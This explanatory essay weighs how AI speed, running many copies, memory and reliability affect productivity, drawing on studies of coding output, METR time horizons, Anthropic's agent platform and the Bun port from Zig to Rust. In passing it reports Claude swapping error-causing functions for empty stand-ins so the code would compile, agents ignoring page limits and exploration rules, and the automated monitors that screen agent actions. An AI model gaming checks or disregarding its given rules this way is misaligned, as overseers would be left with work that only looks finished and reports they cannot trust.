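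| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to launch. In their model, even unlimited automation of one stage increases final output by only a limited amount.

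Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of that limit. Making coding alone 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. Instant coding would then raise them by at most 56 per cent. This is only an illustration, because a commit isn't a fixed amount of work and the developers' hours may have changed.

The gain may have been smaller still for the people who use software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps during the apps' first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to find good ones.

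The study has weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and may have been starting a busy period anyway, although the matching was meant to reduce this problem. A count of releases also doesn't capture changes in their size. If each version now contains twice as many improvements, output has risen by much more than 30 per cent.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that was trying to speed up. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

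Output was nearly double in April 2026, ten months later. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used AI and then kept growing with experience. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The strain appeared in review, where each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated review covered more of them than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the number of fixes after merging both stayed flat, so quality didn't visibly fall. But design mistakes that take years to cause trouble wouldn't have shown up yet.

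### Reorganising around the slow step

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the project stays the same, but people have a strong reason to change it once one step becomes the bottleneck. In the 12-month example, halving the 2.4 months of other work would make the whole project about nine times faster instead of 4.8 times.

The company that He and colleagues studied did something like this when it let software take over much of its reviewing. They also note that the computers firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, trained people in new skills and let more employees make decisions. If AI follows the same pattern, the small rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found may grow as firms make similar changes.

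Reorganising is harder than buying another tool, though. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked, 71 per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. But developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume, partly because colleagues were submitting more and larger changes, sometimes without taking much responsibility for what the AI had written.

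The developers found other changes more useful. Some teams made authors check their own work with AI before submitting it, and some managers gave people proper time to review. These are ordinary office improvements that keep a person in the process.

Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Debian, which maintains a free operating system, requires human review of every change. A firm that chooses to drop human review gets its software sooner but loses a check on the AI.

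Thinking faster does not make a cell culture grow faster. But a laboratory might need fewer cultures if an AI spent the equivalent of a year planning each experiment, or the laboratory might replace some cultures with simulations. How much time this would save depends on how well simulations predict real cells, and testing that takes experiments.

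## What running many copies adds

An AI has to wait for an experiment to finish, however fast it thinks. Its owners can use that time by running more copies, each working on something else. A copy is one running instance of a trained model. Running more copies, like thinking faster, is part of the second strand of the possible-minds argument.

### Why a model can be copied and a person can't

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the result is an ordinary computer file. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a connection that carries ten gigabytes a second can copy to another machine in 100 seconds. The copy has every skill the original acquired in training.

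Once an AI model has been trained, running another copy takes only another computer. A surgeon's skill can't be copied this way, because it is stored in the connections between her neurons, and nobody can read those out or write them into another brain. Each new surgeon therefore has to train for a decade or more.

### How many copies the training computers could run

The computers that trained a model are available for other work once training ends. Suppose a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, has N parameters and was trained on a text of D tokens.

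1. To produce one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations.
2. In training, it does the same for each token of text and then works out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token and 6ND in total.
3. The computation used for training could therefore produce 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.
4. If D is 15 trillion, that is 45 trillion tokens.
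5. A copy that produces 10 tokens a second produces about 315 million a year, so 45 trillion tokens are enough for roughly 143,000 copy-years.

A copy-year is one copy running for a year without a break. If training took three months, the same computers could run about 570,000 copies at once, each producing ten tokens a second. That is around 450 words a minute, nearly nine times as fast as an average person types. The model's size cancels out of this estimate, because a larger model needs more compute to run but also needed more to train.

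Most of what this estimate leaves out would lower it. A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can use them, and it is often idle until they arrive. Running many copies together helps, since one fetch can serve them all, but each copy also needs its own record of the text it has processed. With a long document, that record fills memory that other copies could have used, and reading it adds work for every new token. Reasoning before answering also uses tokens. If each copy writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, 143,000 copies produce only as much finished text as 13,000 would without reasoning.

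The estimate would be higher if it included training by trial and error, which 6ND leaves out. A developer who used as much computing power for that as for the rest of training would have enough for twice as many copy-years.

Holden Karnofsky's estimate in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* is far higher. He argues that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google. To get 300 million copy-years from the calculation above, a developer would have to train on about 32 quadrillion tokens, some 2,100 times the number used there. Karnofsky's figure depends on the assumption, from the framework he uses, that developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it.

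In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says that number of instances matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

All these figures assume that the developer has no other use for the computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarised an estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A developer that wanted 100,000 copies for its own research would have to turn away paying customers.

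### Collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term *collective superintelligence* for a system of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. No member has to be cleverer than a person. Companies and scientific communities are already collective intelligences, and they can do things no individual could, such as design an airliner. Bostrom thinks collectives do best on problems with parts that members can solve and check separately.

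Shah and colleagues add that merely automating what people can already do, and running it at much larger scale and speed, might produce results "qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish". Large human organisations give some reason to believe this, and copies have advantages that no human organisation has:

- A company can start a thousand copies at noon and stop them at five, without recruiting or dismissing anyone.
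- If a copy has spent a day reading a firm's accounts, its owners can duplicate it along with everything it has read. Twenty duplicates can then follow twenty different suspicions.
- An improvement to the model reaches every copy as soon as the owners replace the file. Putting a thousand employees through a 40-hour course takes 40,000 hours of their time.
- Owners can have work checked by a copy that has never seen the author's reasoning. A colleague who sat through the planning meetings can't forget them.

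Copies don't automatically share improvements. What one copy works out during a task usually stays in its own working text and doesn't change the model's parameters. It reaches the other copies only if that copy writes it down for them or developers train it into the next version.

### Why a thousand copies don't do a thousand times the work

Each added worker usually contributes less than the one before. Some workers duplicate what others are doing, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows faster than the number of workers, from 45 pairs among 10 workers to 499,500 among 1,000. Economists often represent this by assuming that output grows as the number of workers raised to some power below 1. If that power is 0.5, a square root, 1,000 copies produce about 32 times as much as one copy.

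| Copies | Power of 0.5 | Power of 0.7 | Power of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 25 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 126 | 501 |
| 143,000 | 378 | 4,062 | 43,600 |

How much the copies add depends heavily on the power to which their number is raised, which differs from task to task. Labelling photographs would have a power close to 1, since no copy needs to know what the others have labelled. A proof in which each step depends on the last would have a power close to 0. Amdahl's law limits the gains from adding copies, just as it limits the gains from speed.

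Speed is therefore usually worth more than numbers. One copy that runs 100 times faster can do the work of 100 copies in sequence, but 100 copies can't speed up a chain of steps that depend on each other. One guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that the pace of AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. By the square-root rule, five times as many researchers would do only 2.2 times the work, so the pace would rise by less.

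### Many attempts at one problem

The copies can also all work on the same problem. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. But a model that solves 5 per cent of problems may solve the same one in twenty every time and never solve the rest, so 50 attempts would be no better than one.

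In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a language model make repeated attempts to fix real software faults. It fixed 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each, and 56 per cent with 250 attempts each, where a fault counted as fixed if any attempt worked. If every fault had been equally hard and every attempt independent, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Extra attempts helped a great deal, but many faults remained unfixed.

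Someone also has to find the attempt that worked. A program can test a software fix or check a formal proof, so one success among 250 attempts is enough. Checking many attempts this way may have helped AI solve some Erdős problems. Where no such test existed, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer or having another model choose, but neither method improved much after a few hundred attempts. A company with 250 marketing plans, one of them excellent, still has to work out which one it is.

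### Votes and shared mistakes

Suppose three copies answer a question separately, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 24.3 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If they always go wrong on the same questions, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time, and the two extra copies add no accuracy.

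Copies of one model should fall somewhere between these cases. They choose their words partly at random, so some of their errors differ, but they share the same knowledge and gaps from training. If 5 questions in every 100 involve a misconception that the model picked up in training, every copy gets those wrong. If their other errors are independent, a majority vote of three copies is right about 94 per cent of the time, and a vote of a million copies is right at most 95 per cent of the time.

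Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. This makes it harder to catch a capable model's errors by asking another one.

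Human experts share some mistakes too, since they read the same textbooks. But each loan officer also has their own quirks, so an applicant whom one misjudges can try another. If all the loan officers were copies of the same one, they would all misjudge that applicant.

### When agents work as a team

An *agent* is a copy that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with teams in 180 combinations of model, team design and task. On financial analysis that several agents could divide up, teams with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On tasks where each step of the reasoning depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse. A likely reason is that handing work over takes extra steps and passes on only part of the information an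 agent has.

Research can suit a team if there is a clear way to measure success. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum. By Anthropic's account, the agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap they were set to close in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week.

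If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours and closed about four times as much of the gap. So the agents weren't necessarily better researchers, although the last part of such a gap is probably harder to close than the first. At $22.50 an hour, Anthropic could easily afford the extra time.

### The Bun port

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used copies of Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the Zig version had 535,496 lines of code and that the translation took 11 days. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. These are his own figures, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

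Sumner used about 50 workflows, each a repeated cycle of writing, reviewing and correcting. At most four ran at once, with 16 copies in each, so about 64 copies were working at the peak.

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down for the other copies.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
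3. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it and another made the corrections.
4. The new code produced about 16,000 errors when a program tried to compile it, and 64 copies divided these among themselves.
5. Copies then worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks, passed on all six platforms.

About two minutes into the first full run, the copies began to interfere with each other. One shelved unfinished changes in a folder they all shared, another brought them back, and then a command wiped out uncommitted work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and split the copies among four separate folders. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped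 within a few hours.

If 64 copies had run for the whole 11 days, they would have worked nearly 17,000 hours. Three engineers would have taken a year, or 6,000 hours at 2,000 hours each. On these figures, the copies were less productive per hour than the engineers would have been, but finished about 33 times faster because there were so many of them and they worked through the night. The work cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly $10 per hour for each copy.

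Sumner has found 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debugging check. The Zig code had always run that step, but Rust removes certain debugging checks from release versions, along with anything inside them, so the finished program skipped it. Two reviewers had checked every line, but they were copies of the model that wrote the code, so we would expect them to share this kind of mistake. A tired human reviewer could easily have missed it too.

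The port also provides a check on the copy calculation. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, or about 11 a second for each of 64 copies, which is close to the assumed 10. But they also read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. If other work needs the same mix of reading and writing, the 143,000 copy-years shrink to about 15,000. The copies also reread about 72 billion tokens of earlier text, which takes less computation per token but still adds to the total.

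Outside evidence suggests that the new version works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his own computer and found the version number of a Bun release that hadn't yet come out. This supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had already put the Rust version into a product. The result also doesn't seem to be a one-off, since Anthropic says individual developers there translated ten code packages, each with tens or hundreds of thousands of lines, in a month.

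However, translation suits copies unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, the work divided neatly into files, and an existing test suite could show when it was finished. A team designing a new product has none of these advantages.

### Tens of thousands of agents

Anthropic says, as reported in Raj's *AI is now building AI*, that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. By the square-root rule they would do the work of about 173, but nobody outside the company knows what rule applies or how many of the agents were doing substantial work. Anthropic also says Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development that month, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude didn't work fully autonomously in any area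 the company measured.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's, so this ratio doesn't measure how much research the agents did.

Changes in the speed of AI development are easier to interpret than headcounts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times and that AI's own research work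 probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check it.

A doubling is a large change for a company, but a small one for 30,000 additional workers to produce. One reason is that, according to METR, AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Another may be that copies, unlike human researchers, need chips to run, which leaves fewer for AI research experiments.

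People are also still part of the process. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company can't have people watch 30,000 agents, so automatic monitors do most of the watching. Raj reports that one of them checks every action on the platform before it happens. In a sample of more than a billion decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring system also flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

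## What memory and reliability add

The last two advantages in the second strand of the possible-minds argument are that an AI can have a larger and more exact memory than a person and that it doesn't tire. But exact storage is only part of a good memory, and an AI that doesn't tire can still be careless. Anthropic keeps automatic monitors on its agents partly because they make mistakes.

### Four things a memory has to do

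People who call a computer's memory perfect usually mean that it stores things exactly. A useful memory also has to find the right item, use it, and learn from experience. Suppose a lawyer has 40,000 pages of scanned letters. Her computer stores every word, but she still has to find the one letter that matters and notice that it contradicts a witness. She then knows to look for such letters first in her next case.

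Computers are far better than people at storing information. A disk can hold a library for years without changing a letter, and backups protect it if the disk fails. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list very limited working memory and how quickly people lose skills and facts among the weaknesses of human minds compared with machines. How well a language model does the other three jobs depends on where it keeps its information.

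| Place | What it holds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | What the model picked up in training | Blurs rare details and goes out of date |
| Context window (the text the model can take into account at once) | Instructions, documents and the model's own earlier words | Has a size limit, gets harder to use as it fills, and is lost when the task ends |
| Outside files | Anything, word for word | Helps only if the model looks in the right place |

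A model's weights are too small to hold an exact copy of its training text. A model with a trillion parameters can fit in one terabyte. Fifteen trillion tokens of text, at about four characters each, come to 60 trillion characters, which would need 7.5 terabytes even if software could compress English to one bit per character. The model therefore keeps general patterns and common facts but loses most of the detail, and it may fill a gap with something plausible but false, as people do.

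The context window is more exact. Several current models accept a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*. A person can keep only about three to five unrelated items in mind at once, which is why multiplying two ten-digit numbers without paper is so hard. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage a little, because experts can fit a lot into each item. A chess master can remember a familiar position as one item, while a beginner has to remember where each piece stands.

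### Finding and using what is there

A model can have a fact in its context window and still miss it. NoLiMa, a test published in 2025, asks about facts that share no key words with the question. For example, to say which character has been to Dresden, a model has to notice that one of them lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o got 99.3 per cent right in short texts but only 69.7 per cent in texts of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4o is now old, so this result doesn't show how large the problem is today.

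An agent's context window also fills with its own earlier work, including any mistakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to fail as a run goes on. Its projections for longer tasks are hard to reconcile with its success rate per step, so it is useful evidence only for the direction of the effect. If the direction is right, an AI can get worse over a long day without getting tired. Unlike a tired person, it can start again immediately with only a page of notes in its window.

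An agent can have good notes and still fail to use them well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to write research papers of at most nine pages. Both agents had the limit in writing, but their papers ran onto a tenth page. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore ideas and how often to ask for reviews.

### Learning on the job

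Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so answering questions doesn't change them. The model can learn from examples in its context window, but it loses what it learned when the task ends unless it has written something down.

Developers can also train the model further on records of its work. This takes time, because models need many examples and because training on new material can damage older skills, so engineers have to test the new version before they replace the old one.

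An AI that relies on notes is like a new employee who gets an excellent handover document every morning. The document leaves out whatever its writer didn't think to mention, such as which customer pays late but always pays. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR compares AI with skilled people who are new to a task, such as freelancers, and similarly warns that someone who already knows a project would often need less time.

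AI can already store more text than people can and hold more of it at once. Its advantage in finding and using that text is only partial, because models are very fast at this but not dependable. The claim that an AI will learn steadily from its own experience, as a good employee does over several years, is still a forecast.

### How small errors add up

An AI doesn't tire, so its thousandth hour of work can be as good as its first, but it can still make mistakes in either. Even a low error rate matters a great deal in a long task. If every step has to go right and errors are independent, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

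| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the table, one mistake ruins the whole task, but mistakes can often be corrected. A programmer who mistypes a name, for example, gets an error message and fixes the name. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage. Its chance of finishing 100 steps then rises from 37 to 90 per cent, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none.

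### Ord's half-life

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve that shows how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The AI's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter, because the AI succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

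The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for this curve. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. Success rates then decline like a radioactive substance, and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life:

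chance of success = 0.5^(length of task / 50% horizon)

Ord uses this to explain why an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25 per cent chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80 per cent horizon is the 50 per cent horizon multiplied by ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32. The 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, which is close for such noisy data.

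In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans 4 hours 49 minutes with a 50 per cent success rate, but that the task length fell to 27 minutes for an 80 per cent success rate, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

1. Four hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes.
2. The half-life model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 0.32 × 289, or about 93 minutes.
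3. METR's estimate was less than a third of that.

METR's 50 per cent figure was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But even at the bottom of that interval, a constant failure rate would give an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes, which is longer than the one METR measured. Other models showed the same mismatch. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones, when a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter.

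### Why the prediction missed

Part of the gap may come from how METR fits its curve, which has only two adjustable numbers to set its position and steepness. METR (2026) explains in a research note that the 80 per cent horizon is therefore not a fully independent measurement. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the estimated 80 per cent horizon even if the model is no worse at short tasks. METR said that Opus 4.5 did unusually well on longer tasks.

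The 27-minute figure also falls in a range where a task's length poorly predicts its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slightly different success rate in that range could therefore move the estimated horizon by many minutes.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a wide gap too, as Ord pointed out in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on the easy half of its tasks and one hour on the hard half. Its overall success rate falls to 80 per cent at about 42 minutes, when it has begun to fail the hard tasks, and to 50 per cent at about 3.9 hours, when it fails nearly all of them. The half-life model would wrongly predict an 80 per cent horizon of 76 minutes from the 50 per cent figure, even though the failure rate is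 constant within every task.

Real tasks seem to be mixed in this way. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Another possibility is that the failure rate falls during a task, because an agent that has survived the first hour has probably understood the problem. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows for this:

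chance of success = e^(−(length / s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as Ord supposed, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, so by this measure people's failure rate falls faster. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this analysis and wrote that AI agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

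This still doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80 per cent horizon is about 44 minutes, and a horizon of 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected a low value for this model and was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AIs.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that Hamilton's method can't show whether failure rates fall during a task. Because some tasks are easy and others hard, the same curve could come from failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task when the 80 per cent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 per cent one, as it was for Opus 4.5.

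Running each task more than once helps to separate these cases. Suppose an agent solves half of all two-hour tasks. It will succeed twice in a row on a quarter of them if every attempt is a coin toss, but on half of them if it always solves the same half and never solves the rest. With repeated runs, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly fell. METR's older data showed signs of a rise for the five leading models, but in the newer data these signs disappeared for tasks on which METR had actually timed people. The analysis depends on assumptions that these data can't test, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports checking it.

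The dispute matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve implies, and both curves fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The latest horizons

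METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough to test the newest models. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. By May, it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new measurement with much longer tasks. The title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

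A one-week horizon refers to tasks that would take a person a week, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's older tasks came with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up.

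Horizons may also be growing more slowly in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's figures for research tasks inside the company and found that the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Naam is a critic of fast forecasts, and five months is a short period, but these tasks are the kind of work that matters most to a company that wants to automate research.

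### Good engineering and poor research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper, and separate credit for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

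The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on the ideas too soon. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

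The compounding table doesn't describe this kind of failure well, because an agent could get 99.9 per cent of its steps right and still spend six days on the wrong experiment. When something visibly broke, the agents usually fixed it, and one caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main finding. But they didn't recover from a poor choice of direction, which produces no error message.

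Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to each question. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one project. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much AI progress depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a score that a computer can measure.

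### The cost of checking

Unreliability reduces the advantage an AI gets from speed and copies. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and checking an AI's version takes one. If the AI has failed, the person still has to do the job from scratch.

| AI's success rate | Human hours per job | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 3 | 3.3 times |
| 99% | 1.1 | 9.1 times |

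The table leaves out the AI's own working time, so a faster AI wouldn't change the figures. More copies wouldn't help either, because each job they finish needs another hour of checking. Anthropic may show a similar pattern. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR estimated that the pace of the company as a whole had doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain isn't the same as a company's.

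AI can do the checking too, and this works very well where a program can test the result. An agent can keep trying until its work passes, and if it never does, the test at least shows that the job still needs a person.

Research is harder to check automatically. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents asked another AI to review their drafts. It accepted none in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. This is encouraging, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would also have accepted none. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

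Models also showed weaknesses in judgement in METR's November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, says models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. An AI checker could still save time on such work by throwing out the obvious failures, but a person would have to judge the rest.
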